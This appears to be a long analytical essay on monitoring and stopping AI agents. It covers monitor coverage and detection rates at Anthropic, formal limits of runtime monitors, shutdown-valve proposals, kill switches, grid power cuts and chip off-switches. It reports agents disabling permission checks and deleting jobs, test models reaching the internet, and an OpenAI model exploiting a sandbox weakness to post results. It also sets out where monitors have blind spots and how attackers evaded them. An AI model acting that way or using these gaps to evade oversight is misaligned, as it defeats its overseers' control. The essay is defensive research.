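For a session with 20 edits and commands, this is $1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. Anthropic's supervisor detected 91% of attacks in its largest test. If all employees use the agent equally, the monitor would effectively cover $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.91 \approx 0.08$ of single actions, or 8%, and $0.9 \times 0.88 \times 0.91 \approx 0.72$ of sessions, or 72%. The 72% figure applies to a harmful action early in a session. If the harmful command comes last, only a check on that command will include it, and the chance of detecting it is about 8%.

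By April, Anthropic was running two monitors on most employees' use. One reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt. The table shows the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors examine, and the chance that they check at least one of 20 exchanges if the company samples each independently.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined | At least one check in 20 |
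|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in the most common agent harnesses | Output | 100% | 100% |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 64% |
| Exchanges with consequential tool calls in the most common harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 4% |
| A further sample of all traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% | 0.4% |

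The monitor that reads prompts also examines everything that the output monitor flags. Coverage is high for the harnesses that most staff use and very low for unusual ones. The unusual harnesses may not be safer, so this may not be a sensible use of money. Coverage rates were much the same in August, and according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened on traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even if an incident lasted 100 exchanges, the monitor would have only an 18% chance of examining at least one of them.

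These monitors don't cover the training of models by trial and error, or most evaluations. Training has its own monitor, which Anthropic acknowledges might not reliably catch rare incidents. The company keeps records of all these training runs and of most evaluations so it can investigate later.

A record is useful only if someone examines it. In tests that began in April 2026, Claude models acted on the real internet when they should have been isolated from it. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring, though it believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

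### How often the monitors recognise harm

Published detection rates range from about 0% to 100%, depending on who wrote the attacks. The February supervisor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks from a set that the UK's AI Security Institute provided, and 98% of 46 attacks from another outside group. An older Claude model had generated the simple attacks. Anthropic called this an early pilot evaluation. The company also edited five real sessions to include harmful actions, and the supervisor flagged all five. That sample is too small to prove much, because a monitor that detects 55% of attacks would catch all five about one time in twenty.

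Anthropic had a much lower result on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, each of which it ran ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Axios also says that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, which matches the share of attacks caught at least once in ten tries, but in real use a monitor may have only one try. The eight attacks caught every time account for 80 detections in the 400 trials, and the 12 caught between one and nine times each add another 12 to 108. The monitoring therefore caught the attack in 23% to 47% of trials. Axios doesn't describe how Anthropic built the attacks, so it is hard to judge how closely they resemble what a real model would do.

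According to the April report, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. The monitor that reads prompts flagged nearly all the model-generated attacks but almost none of those that used the tester's best strategy. Its current version flagged five of seven past internal sessions that Anthropic had selected for recklessness or security risk. The output monitor flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena attempts that the company had chosen for their stealth and 72% of single pieces of synthetic reasoning. It sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

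No single $d$ can represent all these results. The five out of seven is the most relevant figure for estimating how often a monitor catches careless mistakes, though the sample is small. The rate for attacks by current models working without help is probably high. But if a model knew the best strategy, the rate could be close to zero, and the share of activity examined would then make almost no difference.

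A flag must also pass the later stages of review. In February, the supervisor produced about 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full sessions. By April, researchers were reading about 50 sessions a week, after an automatic second stage had discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. Anthropic tested that stage by planting five attack sessions in a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. In real use, it did not forward two incidents that the monitor had flagged, in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the second stage missed them because it concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The effective detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage, and the company had not thoroughly measured the rates at the later stages.

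All of these internal monitors review actions after they happen, so their effective coverage is the chance that someone finds out about a harmful one. Finding out can help people repair the damage and prevent a repetition. Anthropic also had checks that could block an action in advance, but it hadn't evaluated them against the kinds of sabotage its report considers.

### Activity that leaves no record

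*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a real case of unlogged use like the one in the worked example. An employee whose AI use was also unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. New blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

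A large gap in monitoring can also go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so the logs looked as they would if no chat had been dangerous.

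Anthropic still had the transcripts and later used another model to search them. That review flagged 62 conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A late review can't block misuse, but it can help estimate how much harm the gap caused, which was impossible for the deleted jobs. Logging all activity is therefore worthwhile even when a company can't review all of it.

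### Whether to examine everything

Full coverage is most practical for a developer's own agents, because the developer controls the harness and the records. These agents may also have access to research clusters and unreleased models. The obvious obstacle is the computing power required. An agent's model processes the session so far at every step, so a monitor of similar size that did the same would roughly double the amount of text processed. Checking one action in ten would add about a tenth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems and to alignment research, in remarks that the newsletter thezvi reprints.

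That expense is easier to justify for the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2% than for ordinary chat, because almost none of that traffic is otherwise examined. Human attention may be the scarcer resource. Examining every action would multiply the flags, and unless the later stages also improved, reviewers could miss the real alarms among the false ones.

With customers, privacy is the harder problem. The provider can recognise an attack spread over many requests only if it keeps those requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who had asked it to keep nothing. This may benefit the customer directly, since the attack may be on its own systems. But a hospital or a bank may have legal duties that conflict with such storage, and the security blogger expects some highly regulated customers to leave. Keeping data for only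 30 days also limits detection. If Anthropic had done this with its test transcripts, those from the April incident would have been gone when the review began in July.

In some cases, the developer has agreed not to monitor use at all. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, runs on classified cloud networks. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company did not monitor its use as of February, though every user needed a security clearance. Anthropic can monitor other large customers to some extent, but not nearly as closely as its own staff. METR argued that the low risk estimate for Opus 4.6 should depend on no other major developer using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

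A developer sees none of a model's activity when people run it on their own machines, and spending more on monitoring doesn't change this. Anyone who downloads an open model such as GLM 5.3 can run it without sending the developer anything, and can leave out any monitor that came with it. A business that runs such a model can still log and check its own agents, and the services those agents contact can watch for attacks, but each sees only its own part of the activity.

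## Whether the condition for a stop can be stated exactly

Even a monitor that examines everything an agent does needs a condition for stopping it. A distance relay trips when the ratio of voltage to current falls below a set value in ohms. Some useful stop conditions for AI agents are just as exact, but others depend on what the agent is trying to do.

### Measured and judged triggers

A measured trigger depends on something that ordinary software can read, such as the money an agent has spent, the network address it is contacting or the folder that a command would change. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a limit of $500. The harness adds up the payments and refuses any that would take the total over the limit. The same payments always get the same result, whatever reason the agent gives, and anyone with the log can check it. Stock exchanges get similar benefits by halting trading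 when prices fall by a published amount.

But the limit is only a stand-in for what the company cares about, which is wasted or stolen money. The harness would let the agent pay a fraudulent invoice for $490 but block a sensible purchase for $510.

A judged trigger depends on what the behaviour means, for example whether the agent is deceiving its user or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. It could catch a fraudulent invoice of any amount, but it is hard to decide what counts. An agent that leaves a failed test out of its report may be deceiving its user or just keeping the report short, and two careful reviewers could disagree about which.

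| Trigger | What the monitor checks | Harm it can miss | Harmless activity it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending over $500 | Total payments | A fraudulent invoice for $490 | A sensible purchase for $510 |
| Connection to an unlisted address | Network destination | Data sent through an approved service | A visit to a new supplier's website |
| Deletion outside a folder | Where the path leads | Loss of the only copy of a file inside the folder | Removal of temporary files elsewhere |
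| Deception of the user | Messages, actions and perhaps reasoning | A false statement that fits the rest of the record | A short report that omits a detail |
| Pursuit of an unintended goal | The task and the whole sequence of actions | A harmful step that also helps with the task | An unusual but useful method |

A deception classifier may have an exact threshold, but the threshold applies to its score, which can be wrong. Clearer definitions help, as Beno found when he added written examples to his rules, but they can't settle every case in advance.

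People can also agree on a fact and disagree about whether it justifies a stop. Perez describes a June 2026 order by the US government that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

A harness can use both kinds of trigger. The spending limit can't detect fraud, but it caps the company's loss at $500 even if a fraud detector misses every fraudulent invoice.

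### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and end the run when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls work this way, and so does a harness that checks each tool call and closes the session at the first violation.

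A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the breach.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech and means that some definite bad event never happens. If $G$ is the set of runs that obey the rule, then for every run $\sigma$,

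$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin G.$$

Every run that breaks the rule reaches some step $i$ after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it obey the rule.

Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For an AI agent, the file might contain secrets. The monitor needs to record only whether the agent has read the file. It allows every step until then, and afterwards ends the run only if the agent tries to send a message. The agent would break the rule at a definite step, so the monitor can stop the run just before it.

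The difficult part is defining "read" and "send". Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. An agent could send the contents by email, in a command that contacts a server, in a file on a shared drive or in the words of a web search. The rule also stops an agent that has read the file from sending harmless messages, such as a thank-you note to a colleague.

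A monitor cannot enforce a rule that the agent must eventually hand control back to its user. An agent that has worked for a million steps without handing back control might still do so on the next one, so at no point has it definitely broken the rule. The builder can instead set a deadline, such as 500 steps, which the monitor can enforce by ending the run before step 501. However, this may stop an agent that was one step away from finishing a long job.

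A deadline in seconds is harder to enforce because a monitor can't stop time from passing. If handing back control only means that the agent stops acting, a timer is enough. If the agent must also unlock a database, halting it before it has done so will still leave the deadline unmet. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

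Halting also can't compel an agent to act. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor prevents a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service. The seller can still choose to do nothing, so the customer may never receive the service they paid for.

A monitor that sees only the steps of a single run cannot always tell whether the run breaks a rule that no information may pass between two agents. Suppose agent A has seen a secret that is either 0 or 1, and agent B then posts 0 or 1 on a public page. In one system, B chooses its number at random, so all four combinations of secret and post can occur. In another, B has a hidden way to learn the secret and always posts it, so the two numbers always match. If the secret is 1 and B posts 1, the visible steps are the same in both systems, although information has passed only in the second. To distinguish them,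 the monitor would have to know what B would have posted if the secret had been 0.

Builders can replace this rule with a stricter one that is a safety property, for example that no agent may write anywhere that another agent can read. A monitor that covers every such place can enforce the stricter rule, but the rule also forbids useful cooperation. If builders keep making the rule stricter, they eventually reach one that is perfectly enforceable but useless because it allows no runs at all.

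The analysis also assumes that the monitor can stop the next step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. An agent with permission to edit its own harness would violate the second assumption, no matter how exactly the rule is stated.

### Monitors that can change what an agent does

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action the program did not take. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Claude Code already suppresses single actions when it refuses one command and leaves the session open.

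Suppose an agent that sells files must never end a run having taken a payment without delivering the file. A run that stops right after the payment breaks this rule, but delivering the file on the next step would repair it. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either refuse all payments or risk a payment without delivery. An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the agent tries to deliver the file, then let both actions through together.

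This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the action the monitor is holding back, and AI agents often can't. For example, if the agent needs an order number from the payment system before it can deliver, holding back the payment also blocks the delivery.

A monitor that can insert actions can also handle an agent that reaches its deadline with a database still locked, by unlocking the database before ending the run. It still can't enforce the exact rule about information, because it observes only one run.

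### The argument from the halting problem

Schneider's result concerns monitors that watch a run as it happens. Another approach is to analyse a system before it runs and decide whether it will cause harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that for a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that is smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, no program can always do this correctly. Their argument has seven steps:

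1. No program can decide, for every program $T$ and every input $I$, whether $T$ will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that it has no general solution.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a checker called Harm can always decide in finite time whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
3. For any $T$ and $I$, a programmer can write a program called HaltHarm that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something that harms people.
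4. Running $T$ in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
5. Harm's answer about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops. As this would solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist.
6. A superintelligence could run any program, and its input, the state of the world, could include any input. A checker for it would therefore have to handle every case.
7. Containing a superintelligence means preventing it from acting when it would harm people and allowing it to act otherwise. This requires the checker, so total containment is impossible.

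The first five steps are sound. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from a research centre on existential risk, traces their core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It objects to the sixth step because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they design it to be easy to check. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could build an advanced AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

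That last suggestion doesn't suit current coding agents well, because much of their job is writing and running new programs. Even short programs can be hard to analyse. An earlier version of the paper, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), describes a simple theoretical computer with five working states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop. Developers can still put such programs in a sandbox with a time limit, so whether a program would run forever rarely matters in practice.

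As a claim about monitoring, the argument is weakest at its seventh step, which defines containment as stopping every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. A monitor that may err on the side of stopping doesn't have to meet the second requirement. For example, a checker could allow a program only if it finds a proof within an hour that the program is harmless. It would never allow a harmful program, though it would block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible and that in the best case the error rate is arbitrarily small but never zero. Under their theorem, all of those errors could be false trips, with no missed trips.

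A runtime monitor doesn't need to predict whether HaltHarm will cause harm. It can let $T$ run and block the harmful action if the program reaches it. The proof makes the harmful action an explicit operation that a monitor could recognise. In practice, a harmful action may be a persuasive message or a line of faulty code, with nothing to mark it as harmful. Recognising such actions is a serious problem for monitors, but the halting problem doesn't cause it. CSER similarly concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when nothing in the theory of computation prevents people from predicting them.

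### What it costs to err on the side of stopping

If danger is much rarer than in the earlier Claude Code example, even a far better monitor produces mostly false trips. Suppose an AI service has 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor detects 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- true trips: $10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$
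- false trips: $9{,}999{,}990 \times 0.0001 \approx 1{,}000$

The chance that a flagged session is really dangerous is

$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the reviews take about 84 hours, more than ten people can do in a working day. If the service stops flagged sessions automatically, it interrupts about 1,000 innocent users a day.

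If there are about 101 false trips for every true one, stopping every flagged session is worthwhile when a true trip prevents at least 101 times as much harm as a false trip causes. This condition is easy to meet if the harm prevented is an attack on a hospital and a false trip delays someone by a minute, but much harder to meet if the stop cancels a week of work.

Even perfect detection would hardly change these figures. It would add one true trip every ten days and leave the number of false trips unchanged. For half the trips to be true, the false-trip rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need to test about 3 million harmless sessions without a false trip. Confirming 99% detection would take about 300 dangerous test cases without a miss. The 187 synthetic attacks in Anthropic's February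 test would have been too few for this, even if its supervisor had caught them all.

Measured triggers can help by limiting which sessions the monitor examines. Suppose the service runs its monitor only on sessions in which an agent has both read a password and contacted an outside address. If 10,000 sessions a day meet that condition, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, the same error rates give 8.9 true trips and about one false trip. But the monitor never examines the tenth dangerous session. Its error rates may also be worse in this group, because a harmless session with a password and an outside connection looks more like an attack than a chat about recipes does.

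### Drift

Narrowing the search in this way requires the harness to keep a record of what an agent did earlier in the session. This record also matters when no single step looks harmful. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the data to a working file and emails the result. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the final email includes raw customer data. A monitor that checked each step separately would probably approve them all.

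The paper's monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how far its actions can be undone. The first two values can only rise during a run. There are 60 possible combinations, and twelve rules sort them into five levels of risk: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. In the example, reading the personal details moves the run from safe to mild, saving them leaves it there, and emailing them moves it to violated, which is permanent because the email can't be unsent.

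To predict violations, the monitor uses statistics from earlier runs. The authors ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent at one level moves to another in a single step. They assumed that the next level depends only on the current one, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. If $P$ is the table of one-step probabilities, the chance that a run at level $i$ reaches a violation within $h$ steps is

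$$[P^h]_{i,\text{violated}}.$$

For all tasks combined, a run at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation on the next step and a 46% chance within five steps. The monitor has a separate table for each of four kinds of task. When the chance of a violation passes a threshold, the monitor intervenes, for example by blocking the action or asking a person.

In this model, every agent commits a violation if it runs for long enough. This follows from the model's assumptions that a violation is permanent, that every other level can lead to one, and that there is no level for a finished task. The paper notes that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

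They tested the monitor on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation, and compared it with simpler methods. The last row of the table is calculated from the violation counts they report for all 357 runs.

| Method | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model that judges one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
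| The same model with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift's monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flagging every communication and data-handling task | 96.8% | 11.7% |

SafetyDrift's monitor gave its warning an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and each check took less than a microsecond. But the kind of task explains most of the monitor's success. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that flagged every task of the first two kinds, without looking at anything the agent did, would have done about as well. The experiment provides little evidence that the monitor can distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones within the same kind of task.

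The test also favors the monitor because the same rules that assign the risk levels determined, for most steps, what counted as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that these rules depend on which tools and files the agent used, not on what it wrote. An agent that removed all personal details from its summary before sending it would still count as having leaked them. The language model may therefore have been right in some cases where it disagreed with the labels.

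A violation here means sending sensitive data irreversibly, so it closely resembles a breach of Schneider's rule against sending after reading. A harness that kept the same records could prevent the violation by refusing the final send, with no need for prediction. Early warning is more useful when the harness can't block the last step, or when blocking it so late would leave the work half done. But it would also interrupt some runs that reach a risky level and would have ended without a violation. If the monitor's rate of false trips held for the service with 10 million sessions a day, it would interrupt about 1.2 million harmless sessions a day.

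*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different failure. In its tests, several models refused a malicious request in text, then gathered information for it or took actions that changed the system. In most cases the model had correctly identified the request as unsafe. But the software did not treat the refusal as final, so the loop of tool calls continued and later steps gradually departed from the refusal.

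A harness could end the task as soon as the model refuses. If the model marked its refusals in a fixed format, this would turn a judgement into a condition that ordinary software can check. But the harness would also end harmless tasks that the model refused by mistake, and it would not protect against a model that never refused.

### Making escape lead to shutdown

Perhaps the hardest condition to state is that an AI system has become too capable to be safe. Developers may not know which abilities to test for, and by the time a dangerous ability is obvious, the system may be able to prevent its own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a proposal in which the system itself triggers the stop.

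Developers would give the system the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing useful work. They would run it inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible, while the inner one would be deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also be enough to break out of it. A system that couldn't break out would do best to pursue its secondary goal, but a more capable one would break out and press the button.

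For example, developers might worry that a system will gain unrestricted access to the web. Conitzer suggests setting up a public website that shuts the system down after a single visit, and telling the system about it. If the system ever gained access, visiting that site would be the quickest way to achieve its primary goal. To guard against manipulation of people, the developers could add puzzles that open the inner sandbox when solved. These puzzles would require an understanding of other minds but be easier than manipulating the staff.

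The proposal replaces a judgement about capability with an event that software can detect. Conventional tripwires also do this, but a system with other goals may have reason to avoid them. Under the proposal, the system's main goal gives it a reason to trigger the tripwire.

Conitzer sets out assumptions under which the proposal would prevent developers from ever building a dangerous system. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there must be a lower combination such that:

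- any system with at least the lower combination can break out of the inner sandbox;
- developers will test a system that lies between the two before they build a more powerful one;
- that system will immediately break out and press the button;
- the developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is by contradiction. If developers had built a dangerous system, they would earlier have tested one between the two levels. That system would have pressed the button, and the developers would have stopped there. The proof depends almost entirely on its assumptions, which Conitzer presents mainly to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof.

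A sudden jump in capability would defeat this warning. Suppose that breaking out takes a skill of 6 on some scale and that danger begins at 8. If developers go straight from a system at 5 to one at 9, they get no warning. They also have to anticipate every dangerous ability, because a system that is good at breaking into computers may not be able to solve a puzzle about other minds. The builder of Schneider's monitor similarly has to find every way to send a message.

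Training may not produce a system that pursues its goals in the stated order. If earlier training has taught it to complete every task, it might finish its useful work before pressing the shutdown button and make large changes in the world along the way. An OpenAI model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used that weakness to post results on GitHub. The model had no shutdown goal, so the case doesn't test the proposal, but it shows that a system may use an escape to carry on with its task.

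A company could also defeat the valve by strengthening the inner sandbox after each shutdown and restarting the system to get the work done. If the system ran for years before shutting itself down, people might come to depend on it and suffer badly when it stopped. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that a system either finds at once or never finds.

Conitzer intends the valve as an addition to other safety methods and warns against relying on it to develop AI faster. Adding it could do harm, because a system whose goal is shutdown might acquire resources to bring that about if it couldn't reach the button. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether a real system with this goal would go straight to the button.

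## What each stopping point reaches and what it misses

A stopping point is a place in an AI system or its infrastructure, such as a credential, an account or a chip, where a person or program can apply a stop after a trigger. The table lists eight, roughly from narrowest to widest. The 90-minute figure comes from a real case, and the delay for chips comes from a proposed design. The other speeds are rough estimates based on how the mechanisms work, and they exclude the time people take to decide.

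| Stopping point | Who controls it | What it halts | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Whoever runs the harness | One tool call | Before the call runs | The session, which may try another call |
| Session | Whoever runs the harness | One agent's loop of tool calls | At the next step | Other sessions, and programs the agent has started |
| Agent credential | The owner of the system it opens | The agent's access to that system | At the next check, or when the credential expires | The agent, with its other credentials |
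| Account | The AI provider | One customer's use of the service | At the next request | The customer's use of other services |
| Model deployment | The developer or a cloud host | Everyone's use of the model through that service | 90 minutes allowed in one case | Other models, and copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Computing cluster | Its owner or a cloud provider | All jobs on those machines | Seconds to minutes | Other clusters, and programs on outside machines |
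| Data-centre power | The site's owner, the utility or the grid operator | Every computer on the site without backup power | At once, or when the backup runs out | Other sites |
| Chip | Whoever holds the keys that sign its licences | Every chip that needs a licence | When the current licence runs out, perhaps after days | Chips built without the mechanism |

A wider stop does not always include the narrower ones. Suppose a company's customer-service agent uses a model in the developer's data centre, and the agent has written a script that sends emails every night from a rented machine elsewhere. If the developer suspends the company's account, the agent can't take another step, but the script goes on sending emails because it never contacts the model. If the company revokes the script's password for the email service, the emails stop and the agent carries on with its other work. Cutting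 power to the developer's whole data centre would affect many other customers and still leave the script running.

### Requests, sessions, credentials and accounts

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has developed Agent Kill Switch, which works at several of these points. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can only apply to credentials that the product manages. If the agent has copied a password from a file or created a new key, someone has to find and revoke that credential separately.

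Revoking a credential may also take effect late. Many services check a password once, then issue a temporary token that they accept until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the owner changes the password ten minutes after the agent logs in, the agent may keep its access for another 50 minutes. Five-minute tokens would reduce the longest delay to five minutes but would require more frequent checks, and even they would not have prevented the nine-second database deletion.

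An account stop reaches all of one customer's sessions, so the provider doesn't need to know which session is causing the harm. It works poorly against an attacker who has stolen keys from several customers, because the provider would have to identify each affected account and would lock out its owner as well as the attacker.

### Withdrawing a model

The US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models applied only to foreign nationals. Perez explains that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a news report he cites, the company had 90 minutes to do so. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. In power-grid terms, the stop had enough reach but poor selectivity, because Anthropic had no stopping point that matched the group the government wanted to exclude.

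The products Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model, though Fable, the public version, had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Withdrawing only one product would have left the same weights in use under the other name. A developer that wants to stop a model has to find every service that loads its weights, including internal tools and services hosted by outside cloud companies.

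The owner of a computing cluster can shut down its machines without knowing which model they are running. However, clusters often restart jobs that end unexpectedly, to recover from hardware faults. Unless the owner also turns off automatic restart, the agents may start running again when the machines are turned back on.

### Cutting power to data centres in Texas

Texas already has a power-level stop for data centres, created to protect the grid. In 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, and more than 200 people died, as O'Donovan recounts in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*. Three years later, the head of ERCOT, the non-profit that manages the state's grid, forecast that demand would nearly double by 2030, largely because of data centres.

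Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, provides two compulsory ways to reduce demand in an emergency. One applies to large customers with backup generators. According to *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, ERCOT must first use all available market services, except those that respond to changes in the grid's frequency, and give reasonable notice. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, ERCOT may then direct the utility to require these customers to run their generators or reduce their demand.

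The other applies when the shortage is severe enough that utilities must disconnect customers (firm load shed). Utility Dive reports that data centres and other large, non-critical users must then accept cuts. Any data centre seeking a grid connection after 31 December 2025 has to build a switch for this purpose. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* adds that, with some exceptions, utilities must have the necessary equipment and procedures before they connect a new large customer. The law also creates a voluntary programme for customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts, who get at least 24 hours' notice.

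This law would be a poor way to stop a dangerous AI system. It is triggered by a shortage of electricity, regardless of what any AI system is doing. A data centre can also relieve the grid by switching to its own generators, without halting any computation. COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy document, reports that the law defines on-site backup as generation that can serve at least half of the site's demand. A site with only that minimum might keep half of its computers running and choose which ones. O'Donovan notes that large technology companies can also move some work to other locations.

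Data centres may become harder to stop from the grid. *Energy storage reshapes data center siting amid US regulatory pressure* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that laws like this one and slow permitting are pushing American data centres towards designs with energy storage that don't depend on the grid. The article relies on an executive at Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment, so it may overstate the trend. But at any site with its own supply, a stop meant for AI would have to disconnect the site's generators and batteries as well as open the utility's switch.

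### Chips that run only with permission

An embedded off-switch is circuitry inside an AI chip that blocks the chip's work unless an outside authority has recently approved it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part of the chip's work.
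2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for use only once. The nonce goes to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid for the nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
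5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until it receives another valid licence.

Each block can do something as simple as sending data left or right, as long as the chip can't compute correctly without it. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip needs only the public key to check a signature, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

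This is a deadman's switch, which acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The authoriser can shut off a stolen chip without finding it, by withholding approval.

The disadvantage is that a chip can keep running until it has used up its current licence. If a licence covers three days of operations at full speed, and the authoriser decides to stop the chip just after issuing one, the chip can run for another three days, or for six at half speed, because the allowance counts operations rather than hours. Shorter licences would stop the chip sooner, but a communication failure could disable chips that their owners were using lawfully. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore contact by another route, if necessary by physically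 carrying the data. A power cut would stop the chip much faster. Because the allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, even a brief cut would leave it unusable until a new licence arrived.

To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

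The authoriser's keys are another weak point. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

### How soon hardware controls could work

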